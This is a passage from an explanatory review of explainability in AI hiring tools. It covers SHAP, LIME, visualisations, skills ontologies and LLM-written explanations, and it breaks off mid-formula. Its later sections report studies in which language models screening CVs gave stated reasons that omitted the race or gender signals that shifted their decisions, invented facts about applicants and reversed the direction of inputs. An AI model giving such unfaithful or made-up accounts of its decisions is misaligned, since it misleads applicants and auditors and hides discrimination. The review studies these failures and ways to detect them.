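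Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on a neural network trained on seven inputs about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

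LIME can give the certificate 30 points where SHAP gives it 25 because the two methods calculate different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. An employer can avoid some of the trouble by choosing a method that suits the question before seeing any results, and keeping to it. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) says that running several methods may also expose errors, but it finds no established way to settle a conflict between them. An employer could therefore send the applicant whichever explanation looks best, and the applicant would struggle to find out.

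### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more serious limitation of methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. Their scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline, and if a model adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

They showed that, for a flexible enough class of models, such as neural networks of moderate size, any score for an input is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the applicant's own value. Knowing only the score therefore doesn't guarantee a better than random guess about whether raising that input would raise the output.

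A second invented model shows how this happens. It starts at 50, adds 4 points for each year of experience up to ten, and subtracts 3 for each year after that. An applicant with 12 years scores 84. Their experience contributes +34 compared with an applicant who has none, but another year would lower their score to 81.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested this on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all tests. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

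The theorem does not cover the shortlisting model because it applies only to models whose inputs have more than a few possible values. It also doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, since all of these methods then recover its behaviour exactly. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model, then running it on altered inputs to get the answer. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of cases where a small change in an input mattered. This takes fairly little computation, but it requires access to the model, which an employer may have and a rejected applicant does not.

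This is a good reason not to use SHAP scores as advice on what to change. A counterfactual explanation suits that purpose better. The theorem is a much weaker objection to using SHAP to divide up the difference between two scores, which is what Shapley values were designed for.

### Contribution and cause

A score shows how an input affected the output, which may have little to do with the input's effect in the world. The 15 points for experience show that experience raised the model's output, not that experienced people do the job better. A long commute might predict departures only because people with long commutes also tend to have low pay. Fresz and colleagues point out that most explanation methods are non-causal.

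An auditor who wants to know how the model behaves may not need to know about real-world causes. If the baseline is an otherwise identical person without the gap, the gap does lower the score by 15.

A person can also misread a correct score. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, studied this problem with 410 HR managers.

### Models that people can read directly

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation can't be perfectly faithful to an opaque model, Rudin says, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, and nobody would need the original.

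Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often not significantly less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs. One example is a three-rule model, based on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with over 130 inputs. Mistakes are also more likely on long forms. If staff mistyped 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms would contain an error.

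The shortlisting model is a scorecard, the simplest kind of readable model. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a more flexible version that learns its points from data. According to *InterpretML* (2019), it learns a separate function for each input, which people can inspect as a curve, and can add functions for selected pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the prediction, converted to a suitable scale. β₀ is the starting value, like the 50 points in the scorecard. Training adjusts one input's function at a time in very small steps, so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. An EBM could represent the certificate and experience bonus as a joint 10 points, so nobody would have to decide how to split it.

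*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, two popular methods that combine many decision trees. Tran's master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Job Recommendation Systems* (2023), adds some evidence from job matching. On a 2012 dataset from the jobs site CareerBuilder, recommendations based on an EBM performed on par with those from a more complex model. However, the case against LIME and SHAP isn't overwhelming, because Tran also found that they recovered most of the critical inputs when they explained individual recommendations.

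More recently, *JobMatchAI* (2026) presented a system that ranks jobs by a weighted sum of six factors: skills, experience, location, salary, company and semantic similarity. Users can change the weights with sliders and see the ranking update. The sum is easy to read, but semantic similarity is calculated from embeddings, lists of numbers that a model has learned to use to represent text, so candidates can see how many points they lost on that factor but not why.

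This is a general weakness of readable models in hiring. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tidy data, but CVs and interviews have to be turned into inputs first, often with another model. Ribeiro and colleagues add that even a simple weighted sum is hard to follow if hundreds of inputs matter. Vendors may also resist such models because, as Rudin admits, it is hard to charge for each prediction from a model that customers could copy onto a sheet of paper.

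Explaining a rejection with a readable model still requires choosing a baseline, and such a model can still contain bad rules, such as the shortlisting model's exclusion of everyone with a gap. But a bad rule is much easier to spot in a small table than in a neural network.

### A recruitment example

*Integrating Explainable AI (XAI) and NCA-Validated Clustering* (2026), from Poznan University of Technology, combines a readable rule layer with a model explained by SHAP. In November 2025, 163 potential candidates for a data scientist post filled in a form about their education, experience and skills, and rated many of their skills themselves. A recruiter set minimum requirements, and 77 people failed at least one of them.

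Software then sorted the remaining 86 people into two groups by the similarity of their profiles. It labelled the group with the higher average on seven key criteria "green", for an interview, and the other "yellow", for the reserve list. The researchers trained several models to predict which group each person belonged to. Logistic regression did best, with an average accuracy of 98.83% over 100 rounds of testing, compared with 95.17% for a random forest and 84.75% for a decision tree.

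These figures measure how well each model reproduced the software's grouping. They don't show whether the green candidates would have done the job better, because the study had no data on hiring or performance. The study does give Rudin some support, since the most accurate model was also one of the easiest to read. SHAP adds little to a logistic regression because, if the inputs are treated as independent, each score is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the average.

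In the SHAP results, knowledge of machine learning and experience in data science were among the most influential inputs. Python, SQL and statistics mattered less, because the rule layer had already removed everyone who was weak in them. An applicant who failed the minimum requirement for Python would need to see that rule, because the SHAP ranking would mislead them by making Python look fairly unimportant.

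## The case for decision visualisations

A list of SHAP scores leaves the reader to work out which input mattered most, what the scores add up to and how close the result came to the threshold. A visualisation can use length and position to show all of this at a glance. It can also show connections, such as the chain of job titles that links a candidate to a vacancy.

Pictures are most useful when there are many applicants. Suppose a recruiter plots each applicant scored by the invented shortlisting model as a dot, draws a line at the threshold of 80, and colours the dots of people with a long career gap. No coloured dots would appear above the line. The recruiter could read hundreds of correct explanations of individual scores without noticing this pattern.

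Decision visualisations can show feature-importance scores, the model's structure, paths through a knowledge graph, or a ranking of applicants. These differ a lot in how much they reveal about the model.

### Charts of feature importance

The SHAP software offers three common charts for a single prediction. One is a bar chart, in which each input has a bar that starts at zero and extends right if the input raised the output or left if the input lowered it. For the applicant who scored 75 against the baseline of 50, the bars would show 25 points for the certificate, 15 for the experience and −15 for the gap.

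A waterfall chart starts each bar where the previous one ended. The applicant's score rises from 50 to 75 with the certificate and to 90 with the experience, then falls back to 75 with the gap. A line drawn at the threshold of 80 shows that the applicant was above it until the gap lowered the score. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) points out that this works only for a single output. A system that sorts job seekers directly into three groups has a set of SHAP values for each group, and an ordinary waterfall can't show them all.

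The order of the bars affects whether the score appears to cross the threshold. If the gap came first, the same applicant's score would go from 50 to 35 to 60 to 75 and never cross it. The software sorts the bars by size, which has nothing to do with how the model works. By default it adds the smallest first, so its chart would end with the certificate and wouldn't cross the threshold either. The intermediate totals can also mislead. When the certificate comes first, the waterfall reaches 75, but an applicant with only the certificate would score 70, because the certificate's SHAP value includes half of the joint bonus.

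A force plot shows every feature's contribution on one line. The 40 points in the applicant's favour extend from one side and the 15 points against from the other, and they meet at the applicant's score of 75.

### The SHAP chart experiments

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether waterfall and force plots are worth their extra complexity. They trained a model to predict house prices in Boston from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, and made charts explaining its predictions for two houses. Each of the 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw one type of chart for one house and a different type for the other.

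The participants answered nine questions about each chart. Two were about which features mattered most, four about whether features raised or lowered the price, and three about the combined effect of several features. Waterfall and force plots show how the scores add up, so the researchers expected them to do better than bar charts.

People did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall charts, even on the questions about combined effects. The force plot roughly halved the odds of a correct answer to the two basic questions, and people took longer to answer them. This disadvantage disappeared when people saw the force plot second, perhaps because the other chart had taught them what to look for. People also did slightly better on the harder questions with the waterfall chart than with the bar chart when they saw the waterfall second.

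The poor results could have been caused by oddities in the default designs, such as the waterfall reading from bottom to top and the force plot putting positive contributions on the left. Collaris and colleagues reversed both and repeated the experiment with 279 new people, bringing the total to 546. The new designs made little difference. The force plot seemed to hinder people less, but the evidence for an improvement was weak. The researchers recommend avoiding force plots and, more tentatively, using bar charts.

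They had also expected people who often work with charts to benefit more from the complex ones, but participants' self-rated visual familiarity had no significant effect on how well they understood any of the charts, even in the combined data. People who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but did slightly worse on the quiz.

One question was what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The correct answer was that you can't tell from a SHAP score, but 91% of participants expected the price to go up or down. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, for example that more crime must lower the price. All three charts encourage this mistake, because a long positive bar for a feature looks like a reason to want more of it.

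### How far house prices can inform hiring

Reading a chart takes much the same skills whether the bars show crime rates or career gaps, so the finding that waterfall charts add little to bar charts probably applies to hiring too. Recruiters will probably also make the same mistake about the effect of a change, because they have firm ideas about the value of experience and qualifications.

The experiments can't show whether visualisations help, because no participants saw the scores as a table or text. Participants also looked at one house at a time, so the experiments didn't test whether visualisations help people compare many cases, which is the strongest reason for using them. Participants answered questions about a chart but didn't have to make a decision about a person.

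Loan decisions are a closer match. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested six chart designs, including SHAP waterfalls and force plots, in studies with 818 non-experts. When the loan model was biased, people with a clearer chart were more likely to notice, and so trusted the model less. Stating values explicitly instead of leaving people to infer them also helped them detect bias, although the effect was small. This is a good argument for clear charts, but a vendor could also exploit it, because designs that made bias less noticeable raised trust in an equally biased model.

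Other readers have struggled with SHAP charts. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, participants called the SHAP plot confusing, and one thought plain text would probably be easier for an average consumer. Another thought the plot could still help people contest a decision by showing them where to ask further questions.

Even the bar chart, which did well in the housing quiz, did badly in recruitment. For *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives, and none of the three groups found the chart very useful. Many of the bars stood for other vacancies and other candidates that the model had connected to the match. The candidates wanted bars for their own skills, to see, for instance,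 that their experience with Excel mattered and their ability to drive a truck did not. The study was tiny, but participants objected to what the bars represented, which the housing quiz did not examine.

### Decision trees

If the model is a decision tree, a diagram of the tree shows exactly how it decides, without estimating anything. The shortlisting model's decisions, though not its scores, can be drawn as a tree with three questions. The first question is whether the applicant has a gap of over a year. Those who do are rejected. The next questions are whether the applicant has the certificate and then whether they have the experience. Applicants who lack either are rejected, and the rest are shortlisted.

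The applicant on 75 leaves the tree at the first question, and can see that everyone else with a gap does too. The waterfall doesn't show this because it explains only one applicant's score. The tree gives a local explanation if the reader follows a single branch, and a global one if they read the whole tree.

The order of the questions still affects the impression the tree gives. A tree with the certificate question first and the gap question last would make exactly the same decisions, but the gap would look more like a final check than a barrier to entry. Trees also get harder to read as they grow, and a small one may not be accurate enough. In the Polish study of data-science applicants, a decision tree reproduced the software's grouping much less accurately than logistic regression did. An employer could instead draw a small tree that approximates a complex model, but that tree can misrepresent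 the model.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

Feature-importance charts and trees are poor at showing why someone with a background in one job might suit another. In an example from the 2023 interviews, a path linked a candidate to the vacancy through the roles of administrative commissioner, assistant and secretary. A recruiter searching for "secretary" could easily have missed this person.

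Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024), in *Creating Healthy Friction*, explain how they made such pictures for the experiment in which real explanations did no better than random ones. They first turned records into triples, each made up of two things and the relation between them. If a job seeker's record lists transport as their current industry, the triple is (candidate, worksInIndustry, transport). The candidate and transport become nodes, joined by the edge worksInIndustry. A vacancy in transport connects to the same node, creating a route from the candidate to the job. Data from Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment site, produced a graph of over 280,000 nodes and nearly 1.6 million edges.

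Nobody could read a picture of that size, and most of it has nothing to do with any particular match. So the software takes 50 random walks of up to seven steps between the candidate and the vacancy, and keeps only the parts of the graph they cover. Relevant connections outside those parts can't affect the score or appear in the picture.

A graph neural network, a model that learns from nodes and their connections, then scores the match. Each node is represented by a list of numbers, which the network updates using the lists of its neighbours. Attention weights determine how much each neighbour counts. The network calculates a raw score e for each edge and converts it into a weight:

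αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Here j is one of the nodes that i draws on, and k runs over all of them. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each node. By default, the interface shows only the three paths with the most attention and draws thicker lines for higher weights.

The simplified picture is much easier to follow than the full one, which a company representative in the 2023 interviews wanted "banned". But participants in the 2024 experiment found it hard to trust three paths when the model might have ignored something they cared about. Some paths ran through other people, such as a candidate with similar skills who had once filled the vacancy, and participants found this argument weak or nonsensical. One of the 2023 candidates found it strange that the path passed through other relevant vacancies that the model hadn't recommended.

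A path visualisation also depends on the data behind it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out that knowledge graphs make the relations between skills and occupations easier to inspect, but that each edge needs a defined source and a policy for updating it. An outdated edge that shows someone working in transport years after they left looks the same as a current one.

Developers may also be tempted to choose recommendations that are easy to visualise. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) describes HKGAT, a system that scores the paths behind its top ten recommendations and reorders the list by how interpretable those paths are. This may be harmless for films, but in hiring a candidate could drop down the list because someone else's path was easier to explain.

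### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights may not show what determined the score, even though the thick lines that represent them look like reasons. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on text models. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, so very different sets of weights could have "explained" the same prediction. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) describes the question as still contested. It cites a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that the answer depends on the test used. One such test is whether a model does worse when it has to give everything equal attention.

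Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on graph networks. They reduced the attention on one edge at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. Developers usually average an edge's attention weights over the network's layers. On seven standard datasets, these averages correlated only weakly with the fall in confidence (0.05 to 0.37 for GAT, a common type of graph network).

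Averaging ignores the order in which the network does its calculations. Suppose an edge has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, but the second layer gives a weight of only 0.25 to the result. If the second layer also uses the edge directly, with a weight of 0.25, its total contribution is:

0.25 + (0.9 × 0.25) = 0.475

The average of 0.9 and 0.25 is 0.575, which overstates it. When Shin and colleagues added the contributions this way, the correlations for GAT rose to between 0.69 and 0.88.

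The results were much worse for GATv2, a newer kind of layer that the job recommender's network includes. The averages had correlations close to zero, and the corrected scores reached only 0.03 to 0.27, although they were considerably better at identifying edges that would change the prediction altogether. None of the datasets came from recruitment, so the thick lines in the job recommender's pictures could be more faithful than these results suggest, but an employer would have to test them to find out.

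Attention weights also can't be negative, because the exponential function in the formula is always positive. A factor that counts heavily against a candidate can have a weight of 0.9 and a thick line, just like a strong point in their favour. If the shortlisting model worked this way, the career gap could be the thickest line connecting the applicant to the job. Participants in the 2024 experiment struggled to understand why factors they considered irrelevant had high weights. One explained a wrong choice by saying that the thicker lines made that candidate's connection look much stronger.

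Switching to a separate explanation tool may not help. According to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), GNNExplainer gives a score of zero to edges that count against the prediction, so the career gap would look irrelevant. For yes-or-no predictions, running the tool again for the opposite answer reveals the missing evidence.

A more direct solution is to build the distinction into the model. *OKRA* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2025) is a job recommender with separate attention weights for positive and negative contributions, and for the candidate's side and the company's. One picture could therefore show why the candidate might want the job, and another why the employer might want the candidate. OKRA still outperformed the best text-based system on the Zhaopin data, scoring 0.85 against 0.74 for the quality of its top ten, where 1 is a perfect ranking. However,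 the researchers had not yet tested its explanations with users, and labelling a weight as negative doesn't guarantee that it faithfully reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

Some recommenders produce the path as they make the recommendation, rather than picking one out afterwards. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) uses a recommender that learns by trial and reward to move through a graph, for example from a user to the film *Interstellar*, to the drama genre, to the film *Dark Water*. The recommender also gives a value for each step. The path is the route the system actually took, but it doesn't show why the system preferred that route to others.

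### Rankings

The recruiters in the 2023 interviews had a simpler chart in mind, showing the top ten matches sorted by score, to help them decide which to explore. This is probably the most practical way to compare many applicants, but a ranking can make trivial differences look important. Everyone on the invented model's shortlist scores exactly 90, so a ranking would put someone first arbitrarily.

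Real systems have a similar problem when their scores are uncertain. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) compared rankings based on a single score with rank sets, which account for this uncertainty. The two generally matched poorly. Their similarity was 0.695 for a pharmaceutical warehouse job but only 0.010 for a sales executive job, which suggests that the choice of candidates to show the recruiter can be arbitrary.

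A dashboard could show each applicant as a bar spanning the ranks they might plausibly hold. If the bars for the applicants ranked tenth and thirtieth overlapped, a recruiter who had planned to interview the top ten would have good reason to read some of the other applicants' files first.

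## The case for semantic explanations

Semantic explanations use terms that recruiters and applicants already know. A recruiter might say something close to "She ran a hospital stockroom, which covers the requirement for inventory control" to a colleague, and the applicant can tell straight away whether it is true. A chart can show a recruiter that a career gap lowered an applicant's score by 15 points, but the recruiter still has to work out what that means for the job. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that nobody can expect a job applicant to know what a SHAP value of +0.135 means.

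Words can also express relations between features that a score can't. In the invented shortlisting model, Shapley values have to split the joint bonus between experience and the certificate, but one sentence can explain that experience counts for more if the applicant also has the certificate. One sentence can also state a strict rule, such as "Nobody with a career gap of over a year can reach the shortlist."

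But a false reason can read just as well as a true one. A faithful explanation for the applicant who scored 75 would be "The application fell five points short of the threshold because a career gap of over a year lowered its score by 15 points." A plausible but false one would be "The applicant shows limited leadership potential." The model has no input for leadership, so this can't be the reason. An applicant who believed it might spend a year leading a team, apply again and score 75 again. The false explanation would also be harder to dispute, because disproving an impression is harder than proving that a date is wrong.

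How far a recruiter should trust a semantic explanation depends on what produced it, but explanations from different sources may look identical on screen. Software can match a CV against a list of skills and fill in a template. A language model can put another model's scores into words, or it can assess the applicant itself and then generate reasons for its assessment.

### Skills ontologies and templates

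An ontology is a structured vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. The European Commission's *ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations)* page presents one for the labour market, a multilingual dictionary that gives employers, job seekers and educators a common language. ESCO marks the skills associated with each occupation as essential or optional (*Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment*, 2025). *Toward a traceable, explainable, and fair JD/Resume recommendation system* (Barrak, 2021) proposed combining ontologies like this with language models to explain matches to recruiters and companies.

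Suppose a payroll job requires five skills: payroll processing, bookkeeping, spreadsheets, pension administration and employment law. An applicant's CV shows the first three. It also mentions benefits administration, which the ontology lists as related to pension administration, and it has nothing on employment law. If the software gives full credit for a match and half credit for a related skill, the coverage score is:

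(3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.7

A template then turns the result into text: "The applicant has three of the five required skills: payroll processing, bookkeeping and spreadsheets. Experience in benefits administration partly covers pension administration. The CV does not mention employment law."

If the employer ranks applicants by coverage, this explanation matches the decision about as closely as text can. Each statement corresponds to a term in the sum, and the template has no slot for a remark about leadership. However, the explanation leaves out the choice of how much a related skill should count. With no credit for benefits administration, the score would be 0.6, and with full credit it would be 0.8. If the threshold were 0.75, the applicant would have failed because somebody decided to give a related skill half credit instead of full credit.

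The software also has to recognise skills before it can count them. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) describes a tool that links sentences in job advertisements to ESCO skills. The tool compares their embeddings and accepts a match only if the similarity exceeds 0.87. A CV reader built the same way could miss an applicant's knowledge of employment law because the applicant described it unusually and the similarity was only 0.86. The explanation "The CV does not mention employment law" would then be false, even though the template reported the calculation correctly.

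The ontology can be wrong too. The European Commission (2021) admitted in a working document that some occupations in ESCO had very detailed skills attached while others had only general ones. An excessive number of skills for one occupation would make it hard for anyone to get a high coverage score, and the Commission has since corrected occupations with this problem. New skills are also missing until an update adds them. The Commission's *ESCO v1.2* page lists 42 new skills and 196 new knowledge concepts in the May 2024 release, which the Commission prepared with help from AI.

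A template is much less informative when something other than the matches determines the ranking. *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System* (Al Awad and Omar, 2026) describes a search tool for about 31,000 LinkedIn vacancies. Someone who searches for "remote junior data analyst London" sees which of those words a vacancy matched and which filters the system applied. The basic ranking gives 60% of the weight to word overlap and 40% to similarity between embeddings. An optional second neural model can re-rank the best results, and its score gets 70% of the weight, which reduces the weight of direct word overlap to 18% (0.6 × 0.3).

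The matched words are real, and the neural models also process them, so their influence on the ranking may be greater than 18%. But a user could easily think the list explains the whole ranking. Al Awad and Omar acknowledge that the list doesn't fully explain how the embeddings work, but their tool does at least show whether a result came mainly from word overlap, semantic similarity or re-ranking.

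### Putting another model's scores into words

Many hiring models have no ontology, but an employer can still calculate SHAP values and ask a language model to explain them in prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested how accurately language models do this. For one of their four datasets, a survey of private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia, they trained a model to predict who would leave and imagined an employer that denied promotion to anyone likely to do so. They then gave five language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, along with the three inputs that had the largest SHAP values for each employee, and asked for an explanation addressed to that employee.

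The researchers checked whether each explanation gave the right value for an input, the right order of importance and the right direction, meaning whether the input counted for or against the person. Direction caused the most trouble for the smaller models.

| Language model | Directions correct, employee data | Directions correct, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
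| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 92.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 71.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.0% | 71.2% |

Most of these errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In 86% of them, the explanation presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. For instance, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour in the turnover model, but GPT-4o mini got this backwards in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. That is a reasonable belief about employees in general, but it was false of the turnover model.

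Some groups got more false explanations than others. About half of the women had one to five years' experience, compared with a quarter of the men, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important input to 37% of women and 70% of men. The gap between younger and older employees was similar, and telling the language model that the younger ones were older made almost no difference. The errors varied with the amount of experience, which happened to differ between the groups.

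GPT-4o mini also made up facts. It told employees who had outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included gender, age and health. Withholding these protected characteristics is a sensible precaution, but the error occurred in 20 cases when the researchers did so.

The two most accurate models showed none of these differences in faithfulness between groups, so a better model may solve much of the problem, though not necessarily all of it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections from law school, 38% of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role. The explanations had a limit of 250 words, and those with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

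Employers can at least check the text against the SHAP values. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes software that extracts the rank, direction and value of each input from the explanation, compares them with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for correction. This would catch the error about work experience, but it could miss an invented motive. "The gap lowered your score because it suggests a lack of commitment" has the right direction for the applicant on 75, and could pass every check. The SHAP values show only that the gap lowered the score and by how much, so the claim about commitment has no basis in them. Any problems with the SHAP values, such as a badly chosen baseline, also carry over into the text.

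### When the model that decided gives its own reasons

Employers can also give a CV and a job description to a general-purpose language model and ask whether to interview the person, and why. The reasons then can't be compared with a coverage sum or SHAP table. If the model writes its reasons after the decision, they can't have caused it. If it reasons first, the reasoning can affect the decision, but so can any part of the CV in the prompt, including the applicant's name.

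Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two ways such reasons can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation omits something that affected the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't. They illustrate incompleteness with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations mentioned skills and age, and sometimes suggested that an older candidate would have more experience, but none gave gender as a reason.

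Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same thing in a more realistic simulation. They took 111 real IT CVs, varied the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked language models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts the instruction worked well, and interview rates barely differed between groups.

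Adding the name and location of a real company and a description of its culture brought the differences back. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points when they were given details about Meta and answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

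Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in any justification. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, and again found no reference to that signal in the reasoning. Chance may account for a few of those changes, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 or 11 points in one direction. A recruiter reading the justifications one at a time could not have noticed that demographics had affected the decisions.

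Removing names may not help much either. When Karvonen and Marks anonymised the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions Howard or Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges differ in more than race, but adjusting the models' internal representation of race also reduced this gap, which suggests that race accounted for a large part of it.

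These models are old, but tests on somewhat newer ones gave similar results. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for hidden influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). A language model reads some of the applications and suggests attributes that might matter. The software then creates pairs of applications that differ in one attribute, runs both through the model being tested, and checks whether the decisions differ systematically and whether the reasoning cites the attribute.

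In the hiring test, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, and usually without citing gender or race. One model also preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. The study used Karvonen and Marks's CVs, so its evidence is not fully independent of theirs. It also used a single software engineering job, so it can't show whether the models would favour women for other kinds of work.

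Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute unusually often, in 67.5% of its initial responses compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, Arcuschin and colleagues counted an influence as disclosed even if the reasoning dismissed it as irrelevant. A model could therefore be counted as transparent if it wrote that race was not a factor, even when race affected its decision.

### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

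It would be a mistake to conclude that these explanations are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, one of which concerned employees who might leave their jobs. Five other language models made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

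(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, would score 30%, because it would remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were informative. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

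Mayne and colleagues also replaced the explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations did better, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its decisions that other models lack, although most of the benefit came from information that another model could also have supplied.

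This is compatible with the findings on hidden bias. An influence that shifts interview rates by 4 points changes few individual decisions, so an explanation can omit it and still predict nearly all of the model's decisions. Such an explanation may be good enough for a recruiter who wants to know why the model usually prefers certain backgrounds, but not for an auditor looking for discrimination, because it leaves out the influence the auditor needs to find.

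### Checking a stated reason

The easiest way to check an explanation is to require a supporting passage from the CV for every claim. This would expose an invented qualification, and "limited leadership potential" would fail unless the software could cite evidence for it. The check could catch many simple mistakes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between encyclopedia entries and explain what a rejected option lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was in the text.

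An explanation can cite a fact from the CV that had no effect on the decision. The CV of the applicant on 75 may support the statement that they have never managed anyone, but the shortlisting model doesn't use management experience. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that language models screening CVs often gave justifications that didn't match their decisions. They caution that even a justification consistent with the CV might not reflect the computation behind the decision.

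An employer can test whether a fact mattered by changing it and running the model again. Adding five years of team leadership to the applicant's CV leaves the score at 75, while removing the gap raises it to 90. The test is conclusive because the shortlisting model's inputs fully determine its score.

Language models are less predictable, so an employer needs to compare the effect of a relevant edit with the effect of harmless ones. In one of Rastogi's three sets of tests, supplying the fact that a model had identified as missing changed its choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The other two sets showed no reliable difference, and the irrelevant sentences changed some choices too. Layout and style can also affect the decision, and *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) proposes measuring how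 often a decision flips when only the presentation of a CV changes. If an employer deletes a career gap and the decision changes, the cause may be the edit itself rather than the gap. The employer should therefore repeat both kinds of edit on many CVs.

A counterfactual test that changes an applicant's gender must also specify what else should change. *LIBERTy* (2026) generates artificial CV-style statements in which gender affects an applicant's quality only through factors such as education and work experience. Changing only the gender on such a statement tests for direct discrimination, but it would miss a model that penalises work histories more common among women.

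Luo and colleagues make the decision fit the explanation. Their software deletes everything in the prompt that the explanation didn't cite as a reason, then asks the model to decide again. In the nursing example, gender would disappear before the second decision. On a set of questions designed to provoke social bias, this reduced the number of hidden influences on one model from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number for a smaller model that cited different factors each time. The method also leaves unsound reasons in the prompt, so leadership stays if the first explanation cites it. And if the software deletes the name but keeps Howard University, the model can still infer race.

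The remaining option is to look inside the model. Karvonen and Marks compared the average internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it reads) for text about different groups, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race or gender. While the model read a CV, they adjusted each activation along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

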